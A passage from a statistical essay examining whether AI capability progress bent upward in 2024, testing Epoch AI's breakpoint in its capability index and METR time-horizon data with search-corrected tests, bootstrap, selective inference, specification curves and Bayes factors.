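The line's sum of squared errors is therefore 72% larger than the hinge's. Treating the breakpoint date as known leaves 14 degrees of freedom, which gives F = 14 × 0.72, or about 10. A direct fit to Epoch's published scores gives the same answer, with sums of 237 for the line and 138 for the hinge.

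If Epoch had named 8 April 2024 in advance, the p-value would be about 0.007. The correction for the search adds (3.81/π) × (1/1.72)^6.5, or about 0.036, so the corrected p-value is about 0.04. The result narrowly passes the usual 5% test, with an F of 10.0 against a corrected threshold of 9.5.

Andrews's critical value of 9.11 would have led to the same conclusion by coincidence. It is too strict for a hinge, but it is also too lenient for 17 records because it assumes a large sample, and the two errors roughly cancel.

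### How far the assumptions fail

The corrected p-value of 0.04 assumes that the records are evenly spaced and that their errors are independent and have equal variance. Epoch's series does not fully meet any of these assumptions.

The uneven spacing of the records matters least. Four records came in the first 97 days, followed by gaps of almost a year before GPT-4 and before Claude 3 Opus. Using the real dates lowers L from 3.81 to about 3.66 and leaves the corrected p-value near 0.04.

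The first five models' scores are typically 4.6 points off the hinge line, compared with 1.6 points for the other twelve. Three early models, DeepMind's Gopher and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, account for about 76% of the hinge's total squared error. Epoch urges caution about individual scores from before 2023.

Unequal noise could push the result either way. The noisiest models have little influence on the estimated bend in April 2024, so a standard error that allows for unequal noise is smaller, at about 1.8 points a year instead of 2.3. But the search also covered dates in 2022, where a bend would depend mainly on the noisy models and large F values would be more common by chance. A simulation that keeps each period's level of noise would account for both effects.

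Correlated errors are a more serious problem. The correlation between one record's error and the next is 0.47 around the straight line and 0.23 around the hinge. For a slow pattern such as a bend, correlation inflates F by a factor of roughly (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). Dividing by this factor before applying the correction gives these approximate results:

| Correlation between successive errors | Adjusted F | Corrected p-value, at most |
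|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 0.07 |
| 0.23 (around the hinge) | 6.3 | 0.13 |
| 0.47 (around the line) | 3.6 | 0.35 |

Seventeen records are too few to estimate the correlation well, and the true value could plausibly be zero. But a correlation of just 0.1, too small to detect in a series this short, would raise the p-value above 0.05. For anyone who thinks errors carry over from one record to the next, Epoch's breakpoint is only suggestive. Allowing for correlation also makes real breaks harder to detect, so a p-value of 0.13 would not be evidence of a steady trend.

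The growing number of models explains little of the bend. By November 2025, the hinge line was 11.5 points above the earlier trend extended forward, while having more models could have raised the frontier by only 1.9 points through chance.

### The start date changes the answer

Epoch's usual version of the index leaves out models from before 2023 because few benchmarks cover them. For this analysis, Epoch relaxed that rule but started the data in December 2021, because only two models were available from 2019 and 2020. It reported that leaving out the earlier models does not substantially change its conclusions.

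Leaving out the scores from before GPT-4 (March 2023) changes the size of the bend and strengthens the evidence for it. A hinge at the same date then has a slope of 2.7 points a year before it and 16.2 after, and F rises from 10 to about 36. The p-value is well below 0.01 even after correcting for the search.

The result is stronger with less data because the window now starts with an unusually strong model, GPT-4. It was 5.3 points above the hinge line fitted to the full series, so starting from it makes progress over the following year look very slow and the later bend look sharper. The "pause" in global warming that began in a hot year had the same cause. The result also depends heavily on GPT-4's score, which is uncertain, with an Epoch interval of 114.6 to 132.7 points. If the score were at the lower end and the others stayed the same, the bend at that date would shrink from 13.5 points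 a year to about 3.

The full series resembles the pattern that Casini and Perron say a one-break test has trouble detecting. The top score rose about 17 points a year from Gopher to GPT-4, about 1 point a year from GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, and about 17 points a year from then until Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. A single hinge averages the first two periods into a moderate early slope. On this reading, progress returned to its earlier rate in 2024 after a slow year.

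That reading has the same weakness as the one it challenges, because its three periods were also chosen by looking at the chart. Gopher's score is also very uncertain, with an interval from 82 to 110 points. A double maximum test, run on simulated series with the same dates and noise, would more fairly compare no break, one break and two breaks.

### Why AIC and BIC do not settle it

Epoch's comparison by AIC and BIC penalizes the breakpoint by counting its date as a coefficient. But neither penalty increases with the number of dates the analyst searches, and treating the date like any other coefficient is wrong when there may be no break.

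With 17 records, the hinge has a lower AIC than the steady trend once n × ln(S₀/S₁) exceeds 4, and a lower BIC once it exceeds 5.7. Keeping false alarms at 5% would require a value above about 8.8, and Epoch's was 9.2. The table gives the F value each rule requires and its maximum false-alarm rate on a steady trend with independent errors of equal variance.

| Rule for reporting a bend | F needed | False alarms, at most |
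|---|---|---|
| AIC prefers the hinge | 3.7 | 34% |
| Ordinary 5% test | 4.6 | 24% |
| BIC prefers the hinge | 5.5 | 17% |
| 5% test corrected for the search | 9.5 | 5% |

BIC is stricter than the ordinary test but still only partly corrects for the search. This becomes a problem when readers treat a lower score as a passed significance test, because neither criterion is designed to produce a 5% false-alarm rate. Epoch also converted its BIC difference into a Bayes factor of 5.7, which depends on the same approximation. According to Casini and Perron, simulations show that a sequence of significance tests estimates the number of breaks better than information criteria do, although some newer criteria are designed specifically for structural breaks.

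A better fit for the hinge also doesn't establish that progress changed on a particular date. Epoch compared the hinge only with a straight line, and left a smoothly accelerating curve for future work. If the true trend curved gently upward, a hinge would fit better than a straight line even though progress didn't speed up abruptly on any date.

### What Epoch's bootstrap measured

Epoch also checked its result with a bootstrap. It created 2,000 new datasets, each by drawing 17 records at random from the original with replacement, so some records appeared more than once and others not at all. The hinge beat the straight line on AIC in 90% of these datasets and on BIC in about 80%.

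This is useful evidence that the bend does not depend on one or two records. It does not mean that there is a 90% chance the bend is real, or that the false-alarm rate is 10%, because every resampled dataset is drawn from the 17 observed records, which already contain the bend. If progress had been perfectly steady and luck alone had produced these scores, the bootstrap would still have given 90%.

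Resampling can also favor the more complicated model. A draw of 17 records contains about 11 different ones on average, but AIC and BIC treat each repeat as new evidence. A hinge that passes close to a few repeated points therefore scores better than it should.

To measure false alarms, Epoch would need to generate its artificial data from the straight line and test all 5,000 candidate dates on each series. The false-alarm rate would be the share of series in which the hinge had the lower AIC. It could be as high as 34% if errors are independent and equally large, and higher if errors carry over between records.

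## Estimating how large the change was and when it happened

Searching the data for the date of a break tends to exaggerate the difference between the slopes before and after it. The correction in the last section limits how often an analyst reports a bend in a steady trend, but it doesn't adjust the slopes, so a break can pass the corrected test and still look larger than it was.

### Why the best-fitting break looks too big

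Suppose progress on an index sped up from 10 to 14 points a year, a change of 4. An analyst considers two possible dates for the change and fits a trend for each. Either fit estimates the change correctly on average, with a standard error of 2.25 points a year, and the two errors have a correlation of 0.5. If the analyst keeps whichever date gives the larger estimate, the estimated change averages 4.9 instead of 4, because noise is more likely to have inflated the larger estimate.

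In *Inference After Estimation of Breaks*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019) analyzed this problem in general and showed that choosing the largest change in either direction pushes the estimate away from zero, so real speed-ups and slowdowns both look larger than they are. (This is Isaiah Andrews, not the Andrews who wrote the maximum-test tables.)

Analysts mostly publish the breaks that pass a significance test, which exaggerates the change further. The slope change in Epoch AI's hinge model has a standard error of about 2.25 points a year. With 17 records, the corrected test requires an estimate about 3.1 times that, so estimates below about 6.9 points a year fail. If the true change is 4 points a year, every estimate that passes is at least 70% too high.

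In a hinge fit, the error affects both slopes. If the bend is in the middle of an evenly spaced series, half of any excess lowers the early slope and half raises the later one, so the ratio grows quickly. The table gives the average result among fits that pass when the true slopes are 10 and 14 and the extra records cover the same period. It doesn't include the effect of searching over dates.

| Records | Chance of passing | Average slopes, before and after | Ratio (true value: 1.4) |
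|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 10% | 8.0 and 16.0 | 2.0 |
| 34 | 39% | 9.2 and 14.8 | 1.6 |
| 68 | 81% | 9.8 and 14.2 | 1.4 |

Epoch's ratio was 1.85. That doesn't mean the true ratio was 1.4, but a much smaller speed-up could easily have produced Epoch's result.

Ordinary confidence intervals can also be unreliable after a search for the break date, especially when the evidence for a break is weak. Andrews and colleagues simulated this with data on American neighborhoods, which economists had searched for a "tipping point" in the minority share beyond which white residents leave. The mathematics is the same as for a break date. When there was no break, nominal 95% intervals for the size of the change contained the right value only 75% of the time with the Chicago data and 62% with the Los Angeles data. With one clear break, coverage was about 95% in both cities.

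### Estimating the size on fresh data

The simplest remedy is to use the existing records to choose the date and only later releases to estimate the new slope. This takes time. If records arrive every two months and scatter by 1.6 points around the line, as Epoch's later models do, a slope fitted to the next six has a standard error of 2.3 points a year. With twelve records, which take almost two years to arrive, the standard error falls to 0.8.

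Waiting for more releases also corrects only one of the two slopes. In the 17-record example, later releases would bring the new slope back down from 16 to 14 on average, but the early slope would stay at 8 because they add no data for 2022. The ratio would fall from 2.0 to 1.75, still well above 1.4.

An analyst who can't wait could choose the date using every second record and estimate both slopes from the rest, but each half would have only eight or nine records. Successive models are also tested on many of the same benchmarks, so the halves may share errors. In *Testing for a Change in Mean After Changepoint Detection*, Jewell, Fearnhead and Witten (2019) tried this kind of split on simulated series of 2,000 observations. The method missed many real changes because it used only half the data to find them.

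Andrews and colleagues suggest adding artificial noise instead of splitting the records. The analyst makes two copies of the estimates, adds a random number to one and subtracts it from the other. With noise of the right size, the errors in the two copies are independent. The analyst then uses one copy to choose the date and the other to estimate the change. If the copies are equally noisy, each has a standard error 41% larger than the original. A refined version recovers some of the lost information, and in the neighborhood simulations its intervals were 17 to 42% shorter than those from an ordinary split.

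### Refitting the break in every bootstrap sample

An interval calculated at a fixed date leaves out the uncertainty about the date. Epoch AI avoided this by drawing new datasets at random from its 149 models, finding the record-setters in each, and searching for the best hinge again. Its 90% intervals were:

| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
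| Slope after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the slopes | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The data are consistent with anything from a modest speed-up to a tripling. The current rate is known much more precisely than the size of the speed-up. The upper limit for the later slope is 1.4 times the lower limit, compared with 2.4 times for the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one. This helps forecasters, who mainly need the later slope.

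With this bootstrap, the interval better reflects uncertainty about the date, but the upward bias remains because the resampled scores already contain the bend. To measure the bias, an analyst can simulate series with a hinge of known size, run the whole search on them, and compare the average estimate with that size.

### Selective inference

Another approach, called selective inference, compares the result only with datasets in which the search would have picked the same break. Jewell and colleagues keep the rest of the data fixed, vary the size of the change, and work out for which sizes the search would still choose that date. The p-value is the probability, if there were no real change, of estimating a change at least as large as the observed one, given that the estimate is one of those sizes.

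Correcting for the search over dates raises the p-value a lot when another date fit almost as well as the chosen one. For example, if the estimated change is 2.5 standard errors, an ordinary test gives p = 0.012. If the search would have chosen that date only for changes of at least 1.9 standard errors, the selective p-value is 0.012 divided by 0.057, the probability of exceeding 1.9 if there were no real change, which is about 0.22. If that threshold were 0.5, the selective p-value would be only 0.02.

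*Post-Selection Inference for Changepoint Detection Algorithms* (Hyun, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes a search that found two breaks in measurements along a human chromosome, only one of which had been confirmed by laboratory examination. An ordinary t-test gave the false break a p-value of 0.0005. Two versions of the selective test gave it p-values of 0.050 and 0.027, neither of which is significant after allowing for two tested locations. The real break's p-value was below 0.00001 in both versions.

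Correcting for the choice of date makes the test weaker and the intervals wider. The test weakens more when the comparison datasets have to match the real one more closely. On another stretch of chromosome, Jewell and colleagues tested 38 estimated breaks and found 15 significant under the strictest matching, compared with 25 to 27 under looser versions. In the neighborhood simulations, Andrews and colleagues found that selective intervals could be very long when there was no break. They recommend a hybrid that limits the length and is correct on average, though not for each chosen date separately.

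Most of these methods are designed for sudden jumps in an average. Carrington and Fearnhead (2024), in *Post-selection inference for quantifying uncertainty in changes in variance*, wrote that existing methods covered only changes in the mean. But *Selective Inference for Changepoint detection by Recurrent Neural Network* (2023) includes a test for the difference between the slopes of two separate lines. Hinges are harder because the lines have to meet, and Jewell and colleagues called one extension to hinges "quite challenging". A single hinge with a fixed list of candidate dates is more manageable, since the chosen date only has to fit better than the others on the list. The usual theory still assumes independent, normally distributed errors of known size, and those assumptions may not hold for 17 AI records.

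### Shrinking the estimate towards no change

An analyst can also pull the estimated change towards zero, using the same formula as for a surprising model's lasting gain. This requires a judgment, made before seeing the result, about how large changes in the rate of progress usually are. If they have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of V points a year, the formula multiplies the observed change by V² / (V² + SE²), where SE is its standard error. For Epoch's observed change of 7.1 and standard error of 2.25, this gives roughly:

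| Typical size of a change (V) | Shrunken change | Ratio of the slopes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points a year | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| 4 points a year | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| 8 points a year | 6.6 | 1.8 |

Shrinkage needs no new data and is easy to calculate, but the answer depends heavily on V, and AI's history is too short to settle what V should be. An analyst should show several values, as in the table, rather than choose one after seeing the results.

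A fuller Bayesian analysis also gives some weight to a trend with no break. Korenblit did this with METR's time horizons and found a bend in early 2024, with the slope rising almost eightfold, from 0.41 to 3.14. But the trend with a bend received only 64% of the weight against a straight line, which Korenblit called "a lean, not a clear win". The estimated change in slope can therefore be very large even when the data only slightly favor a bend.

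### How precisely the data can date a bend

In 1997, the economist Jushan Bai worked out how well a least-squares search can date a break. According to *Asymptotic properties of Bayesian inference in linear regression with a structural break* (2022), under Bai's assumptions about the size of the break, analysts with enough data can estimate the slopes as if they knew the date. But when the break is small, the estimated date varies widely, and analysts usually ignore this uncertainty.

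Bends are also harder to date than jumps. If an index jumps by 7 points and the analyst dates the jump one record too late, the first record after the jump lies 7 points off the line. If the slope rises by 7 points a year, moving the bend by two months changes the fitted scores by at most 1.2 points, which is less than the ordinary scatter.

More data help less in dating a bend than in dating a jump. With n records, the error in a jump's date shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as *A change-point problem and inference for segment signals* (2018) proves. The error in a bend's date shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, which *Jump estimation in inverse regression* (2008) traces to work from 1969. Four times as many records over the same period would therefore cut the error to a quarter for a jump, but only to a half for a bend. No algorithm can get around this limit, since *Localising change points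 in piecewise polynomials of general degrees* (2020) proves a matching lower bound.

For a hinge in the middle of an evenly spaced series, the standard error of the date is roughly:

SE(date) = 4s / (|c| × √n)

Here s is the scatter around the hinge, c is the change in slope and n is the number of records. With Epoch's values (s = 3.3 points, c = 7.1 points a year and n = 17), the standard error is about 0.44 years, or just over five months. Reducing it to one month would take almost 500 records. If the true change was only half as large, the standard error with 17 records would be nearly 11 months.

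An interval for the date includes every breakpoint that fits almost as well as the best one. For 17 records, a 90% interval keeps the dates whose sum of squared errors is within 24% of the minimum. Applied to Epoch's published scores, this gives a range from September 2023 to November 2024:

| Breakpoint | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | 7.2 | 14.2 | 2.0 |
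| 8 April 2024 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.9 |
| 14 November 2024 | 9.4 | 17.6 | 1.9 |

The ratio hardly changes across these dates, so most of its uncertainty comes from noise in the scores. The slope after the break changes more, so a forecast based on it would also change more.

This interval starts and ends later than Epoch's bootstrap interval, although both use the same scores. Neither interval is clearly right. The 24% rule assumes independent, equally noisy errors, but the early models in Epoch's data are much noisier than the later ones. *Continuous Record Asymptotics for Change-Points Models* (2018) shows that uncertainty about a break date is usually lopsided unless the break is large, and proposes intervals that are reliable for breaks of any size.

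Both intervals include part of the long gap in records between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. *Estimating and Testing Kinks in Panel Data Models* (2026) points out that a sudden jump between two observations looks the same in the data as a steep climb. The records therefore can't show what path progress took during most of 2023.

### Dating the bend in METR's data

A reanalysis on LessWrong tested how much the date depends on individual models. It fitted a hinge to METR's record-setting models, then refitted it several thousand times, each time leaving out a random 20% of the models. A reader with long experience of such fits had predicted that the date would move by several months.

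The median date for the bend was late April 2024. Half of the dates fell between late February and early May 2024, and the 5th and 95th percentiles were the start of January 2023 and mid-May 2024. The date is less certain than the middle range suggests, because removing a few influential models moves the bend back by more than a year.

Even this range is probably too narrow, because any two of the reduced datasets share most of their models. For a simple average, the spread of estimates after randomly removing 20% of the data is only half the true standard error. Doubling the range is only a rough correction here, because a break date behaves less predictably than an average.

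The late-April median is about six months earlier than the October 2024 date from Epoch's fit to METR's time horizons, although the two analyses used mostly the same measurements.

### Matching the date to a cause

Epoch linked its break to the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in September 2024. That is five months after Epoch's best estimate of the break date and just outside the bootstrap interval, but inside the interval from the 24% rule.

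The date of the change is so uncertain that an event's timing is weak evidence that it caused the change. Epoch's bootstrap interval covers 17 of the 47 months in its series, so an unrelated event at a random time has a 36% chance of falling inside it. If the true cause has a 90% chance of falling inside, finding a proposed cause there multiplies the odds in its favor by only 2.5. With five unrelated events, there is an 89% chance that at least one falls inside the interval.

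People on LessWrong proposed several explanations for the bend, including reasoning models, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and cleaner training data. The author noted that the bend seemed to come months before o1-preview, and argued that this would hold even if the estimated date were off by a month or two. The October date from METR's data would instead put the bend after o1-preview. Developers also start using a method well before they release the resulting model, and outsiders rarely know how long before.

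Finding a similar date on two measures is weaker evidence of a real change than it seems, because both measures could share a flaw. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* suggests that such a flaw could explain the 2024 acceleration in both the ECI and time horizons. Comparing models that use a method with models that don't would be more informative than comparing dates. Epoch AI later did this by fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models.

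An analyst could report Epoch's estimate like this:

> The top ECI score rose about 1.9 times as fast after the break as before it (90% interval 1.3 to 3.1). We chose the break date by searching the same 17 records we used to estimate the speed-up, so the true speed-up is probably smaller. The break was somewhere between March 2023 and August 2024, which is too uncertain to identify a cause.

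## Comparing many windows and models instead of picking one

Even a careful summary of Epoch AI's breakpoint depends on one index, one start date and one kind of curve. An analyst can instead publish results for every defensible choice, score different curves on how well they forecast, or average over the possibilities, weighting each by an explicit probability.

### Reporting every defensible analysis

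Steegen et al. (2016) proposed multiverse analysis, in which researchers list the reasonable options at each step of preparing their data, run the same test on every combination, and publish all the results. In a psychology paper on the menstrual cycle, religious belief and voting intentions, they found five arbitrary choices, such as which days of the cycle count as fertile. Combining the options gave 120 versions of the paper's first dataset and 210 of its second.

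In the first dataset, the original researchers found an effect on religiosity with p = 0.012, but only 7 of the 120 versions gave a p-value below 0.05. For voting preferences in the second dataset, 46% of the 210 versions did. Much of the variation in some results came from a single survey answer, "dating or involved with only one partner", which could describe either a single woman or one in a relationship. A clearer question would have cut the 210 versions to 70.

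Comparing many windows and models is still necessary when a plan is registered in advance, because the plan usually specifies only one combination and readers don't learn whether the others give similar results. *For Statistical Transparency* (2016), a response to Gelman and colleagues, warns that stating a hypothesis in advance can lead researchers to construct data that support it.

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, suggest registering the whole set of analyses instead. They list every valid, non-redundant analysis, plot the estimates from lowest to highest, and test the set as a whole. Below each estimate, a column of dots marks the choices that produced it, so readers can see which choices raise or lower the result.

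"Specification Curve Analysis" examines a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. It identifies 1,728 reasonable ways to analyze the data, with estimates ranging from one fewer death to 12 more. Most of the estimates were in the direction the original researchers had predicted, but only 37 were statistically significant. Critics had published four letters, each proposing a different analysis that made the effect disappear. Plotting all the estimates together showed that almost any change to the original analysis would have had the same result.

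### Plotting the rate against the start date

For an AI trend, the most useful version of this plot has the start date on the horizontal axis and the fitted rate (a doubling time or points per year) on the vertical axis. The plot needs a new point only when changing the start date changes which models are in the fit, so a series of 17 records gives at most 14 windows with four or more models.

The table lists some of this plot's values for the 17 record-setting models in the ECI data that Epoch AI published in December 2025. Every window ends with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

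| First model in the window | Records | Points a year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, December 2021 | 17 | 10.9 | 9.4–12.4 |
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 14 | 10.4 | 7.9–12.9 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 13 | 12.7 | 9.8–15.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 12 | 16.0 | 14.2–17.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, May 2024 | 9 | 14.0 | 11.9–16.1 |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 8 | 13.5 | 10.5–16.5 |
| o1, December 2024 | 7 | 12.1 | 8.1–16.1 |
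| o3, April 2025 | 5 | 10.4 | 3.5–17.4 |

The shape of the curve is more informative than any single point on it. With evenly spaced releases and little noise, different histories would produce these shapes:

| What happened | Fitted rate as the start date moves later |
|---|---|
| Steady progress | Stays level |
| Steady progress, but the newest model was lucky | Keeps rising to the end |
| A lasting slope change | Rises until the start date reaches the breakpoint, then stays level |
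| A level shift | Rises, peaks when about a third of the window is before the jump, then returns to the old rate |

The estimated ECI rate is highest for windows starting in early 2024 and lower for later starts, which looks more like a level shift than a slope change. METR's January 2026 estimates follow a similar pattern, with a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 but 120 days over the last four records. However, the ECI intervals for the latest start dates include both the old rate of 10.9 and the peak of 16.0, so the plot isn't enough to distinguish a level shift from a slope change.

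The peak also depends on where the window starts. The three records from February to May 2024 before Gemini 1.5 Pro are about six points below the line through all 17 models. Starting a window at these records makes later progress look faster.

Neighboring points on the curve share most of their models, so five fast windows in a row are not five independent pieces of evidence for a fast rate. The newest model is in every window, so an analyst should also draw the curve without it. Leaving out Gemini 3 Pro raises the rate since February 2024 only from 16.0 to 16.2, but lowers the rate since April 2025 from 10.4 to 7.5.

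To test the whole curve, the analyst can compare it with curves from simulated steady trends. Simonsohn and colleagues ran an equivalent test on hurricane data by shuffling the hurricanes' names, which removes any link between names and deaths. Shuffling release dates would also remove the upward trend, so the analyst should instead add random errors to a straight line, as in the breakpoint simulation. The analyst could then count how many simulated curves have a peak at least as high as the real one.

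### What a collection of results cannot tell

If 25 of 30 analyses show faster progress, that doesn't mean there is an 83% chance that progress sped up. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman discuss this mistake, which other researchers have called the "illusion of probability", in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* The analyses may not be equally plausible, and those that share data tend to agree. Adding ten more windows that start in 2024 would change the percentage without adding any evidence.

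A more basic problem is that the analyses may answer different questions. The ECI's average rate since 2021 and its average rate since 2024 should differ if progress changed speed between those dates. Pooling them would make a real change look like uncertainty about method. Rohrer and colleagues describe a critique of a political science study whose analyses gave widely varying results. Once the critic specified the exact question, many of the analyses were no longer justified, and those analyses had produced much of the variation.

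An analyst should therefore keep start dates on the horizontal axis and draw a separate line for each arbitrary choice, such as whether to include all major releases or only records. The choice of measuring scale should have its own line too. When Nguyen and Fithian corrected for the easy range between 2 and 30 minutes, the estimates changed most for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these moved outside METR's 95% intervals. Models in that range, such as GPT-4o, help set the starting level for any trend "since 2024".

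Another version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) illustrates how much the window can change a forecast. The researchers perturbed their data 10,000 times for each of several sources of error, including the choice of tasks, the choice of models and the human times. Using all the data, their 80% interval for when AI would reach a one-month time horizon ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Using the 2024–2025 trend, the date could be as early as the start of 2027. They had little confidence in this faster trend because it included only seven frontier models.

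Researchers can also disagree about which analyses to include. Two groups ran specification curves on the same three datasets about teenagers' use of technology. One concluded that any link with well-being was small, while the other found a substantial negative link for girls who used social media. Publishing the results for every window makes a disagreement like this easier to locate but doesn't resolve it.

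### Why a close fit is not enough

Researchers can choose between curves by comparing their forecasts instead of arguing about which curve looks most reasonable. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) shows why a close fit to past data can't settle the choice. The paper fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that eventually levels off, to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models. The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve, and its growth starts to slow on 6 June 2025.

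The sigmoid's forecast was wrong before publication. A sigmoid levels off at twice its height at its turning point. This curve's turning point was in mid-2025, when the record on the task suite was around 100 minutes, so it implied a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the data and reached 289 minutes on the same suite.

Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison of errors was also uneven. They fitted the sigmoid to minimize errors in minutes, which gives the longest horizons the most weight, while METR's curve minimizes errors in the logarithm of the horizon. They said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They showed that a curve with a plateau could fit the past well, but the next release showed that this fit was weak evidence about what would come next.

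### Epoch AI's forecasting test

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had accelerated by comparing how well different curves predicted later models. It used four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, from Time Horizon 1.1
- an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for machine-learning problems

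Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, which allowed a jump and a change in slope. A third allowed one breakpoint, but only if it had a better BIC than a straight line. The other five curved smoothly upward, from one that accelerated very slowly to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

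The test used an expanding window. For the ECI, Epoch first fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and measured its errors on later models. It then added one observation, refitted every curve, and repeated this until the data ran out. The first window ended in January 2024 for METR's horizons, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML V2. The main score was the average size of the error over the next six months, a period Epoch had chosen beforehand. Epoch also calculated errors for the next release alone and for three, nine and twelve months.

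Epoch found strong evidence on three of the four measures that progress had sped up compared with a straight line fitted to data from 2023 onwards. Using separate lines for reasoning models and other models performed best overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. A jump combined with a steeper slope could produce a start-date curve that peaks and then partly falls back, as the ECI's did.

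Several of the accelerating curves forecast almost as well as the best one, so Epoch could not give a precise growth rate. To identify these close competitors, it dropped one observation at a time, or a block of 10% of the daily values, and ranked the curves again. A curve counted as one of the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch called this an approximate technique, not a formal test.

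WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a straight line predicted it best. Epoch suggested that the benchmark's rules might explain this. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in recent training. WeirdML V2 also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test might have missed a real acceleration.

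The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. Epoch warned that progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much. It also noted that developers began using more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning at about the same time, so separating reasoning from non-reasoning models doesn't show which change mattered.

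This study is better evidence than a close fit to the finished chart, because each curve was scored on models that were not used to fit it. But Epoch chose the eight curves in 2026, when everyone knew that reasoning models had done well. Nobody could have proposed a separate line for them in June 2024, three months before OpenAI released o1-preview. The six-month forecasts also overlap, so one unusually good model affects several scores. A cleaner test would apply the eight curves, unchanged, to models released after April 2026.

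### The same past with different futures

Moss reached a less decisive result with METR's data. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss estimated the difficulty of every task and the ability of every AI model together, and tried four shapes for how ability grows over time. All four fitted the data about equally well, but they gave very different dates for a time horizon of one month and one of 125 years:

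| Shape of the trend | One month (95% interval) | 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| S-curve with a ceiling | Almost never | Almost never |

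Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the data barely changed Moss's prior probabilities for that date. On choosing between shapes, Moss wrote, "Your priors rule here." The intervals in the table are too narrow because the analysis treats the human task times as exact.

Epoch's and Moss's conclusions are compatible. Moss's main analysis used only Time Horizon 1.1, and Moss noted that those data begin roughly where the bend occurs. A straight line through data from after a bend already has the faster slope, so it can fit well even if progress sped up earlier. When Moss added older models, a single smooth curve fit the bend poorly, but the four shapes still scored about the same. Moss did not try a hinge.

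The scoring method may also have contributed to the tie. Moss compared the curves by how well they predicted individual results left out of the fit. Most of those results fall between earlier and later ones, so the comparison mainly tests how well a curve fills gaps. Epoch's expanding windows are closer to what a forecaster does.

### Putting probabilities on a break and its date

A Bayesian analyst can consider many windows and breakpoints instead of choosing one. They assign a probability to a break having happened, spread that probability over the break's possible dates and sizes, and use the data to update all of these probabilities together.

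The Bayes factor measures how strongly the data favor one explanation over another. It is the probability of the data if there was a break, divided by their probability if there was none. Multiplying the odds from before the data by the Bayes factor gives the odds afterwards:

odds after = odds before × Bayes factor

Epoch AI reported a Bayes factor of 5.7 in favor of a break in the ECI, calculated from the difference in BIC. An analyst who had started with a 20% probability of a break, or odds of 4 to 1 against, would now consider one only slightly more likely than not. The odds would become 5.7/4, or about 1.4 to 1 in favor, which is a probability of 59%.

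The factor also depends on how the calculation treats the date. For one fixed date τ, BIC gives roughly:

B(τ) ≈ (S₀/S_τ)^(n/2) / √n

S₀ is the sum of squared errors around the straight line, S_τ is the sum around a hinge at τ, and n is the number of records. For 8 April 2024, the formula gives a factor of about 24, which would be right if someone had named that exact day in advance. Epoch counted the date as an extra coefficient, which divides the factor by another √17 and gives 5.7.

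A more direct method is to calculate B(τ) for every candidate date and average the results, weighting each by the probability of its date. Epoch searched dates from January 2022 to August 2025. If all of them are equally likely beforehand, the average for Epoch's published scores is about 4.6. Most of those dates fit much worse than April 2024, which lowers the average.

BIC also doesn't include an explicit judgment about how large a change is likely to be. The analyst can add one, for example that changes average zero and are typically about 9 points a year in either direction. Adding that judgment lowers the factor to 10 for 8 April 2024 and to 2.3 after averaging over dates.

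| Treatment of the date | Bayes factor | Odds, starting from 4 to 1 against |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2024, named in advance | 24 | 6 to 1 for |
| Epoch's version, with the date as a coefficient | 5.7 | 1.4 to 1 for |
| Average over January 2022 to August 2025 | 4.6 | 1.2 to 1 for |
| Same average, with an explicit prior on size | 2.3 | 1.7 to 1 against |

All four figures assume that errors are independent and equally noisy, and correlated errors would weaken the evidence further. The figures also depend on the prior. If the prior allowed for changes of around 20 points a year instead of 9, the factor for 8 April 2024 would fall from 10 to 6, because the prior would give more weight to very large changes that don't fit the data.

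If there was a break, the calculation using the explicit prior on its size gives a 90% probability that it came between April 2023 and January 2025. A forecaster can average over both explanations. The ECI rose by 10.9 points a year on the straight line and 15.5 after the break, so a 37% probability of a break gives an average current rate of 12.6 points a year. That average is useful for planning, but it isn't the rate under either explanation, so the forecaster should also show the two rates separately.

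### Do the analyst's intentions matter?

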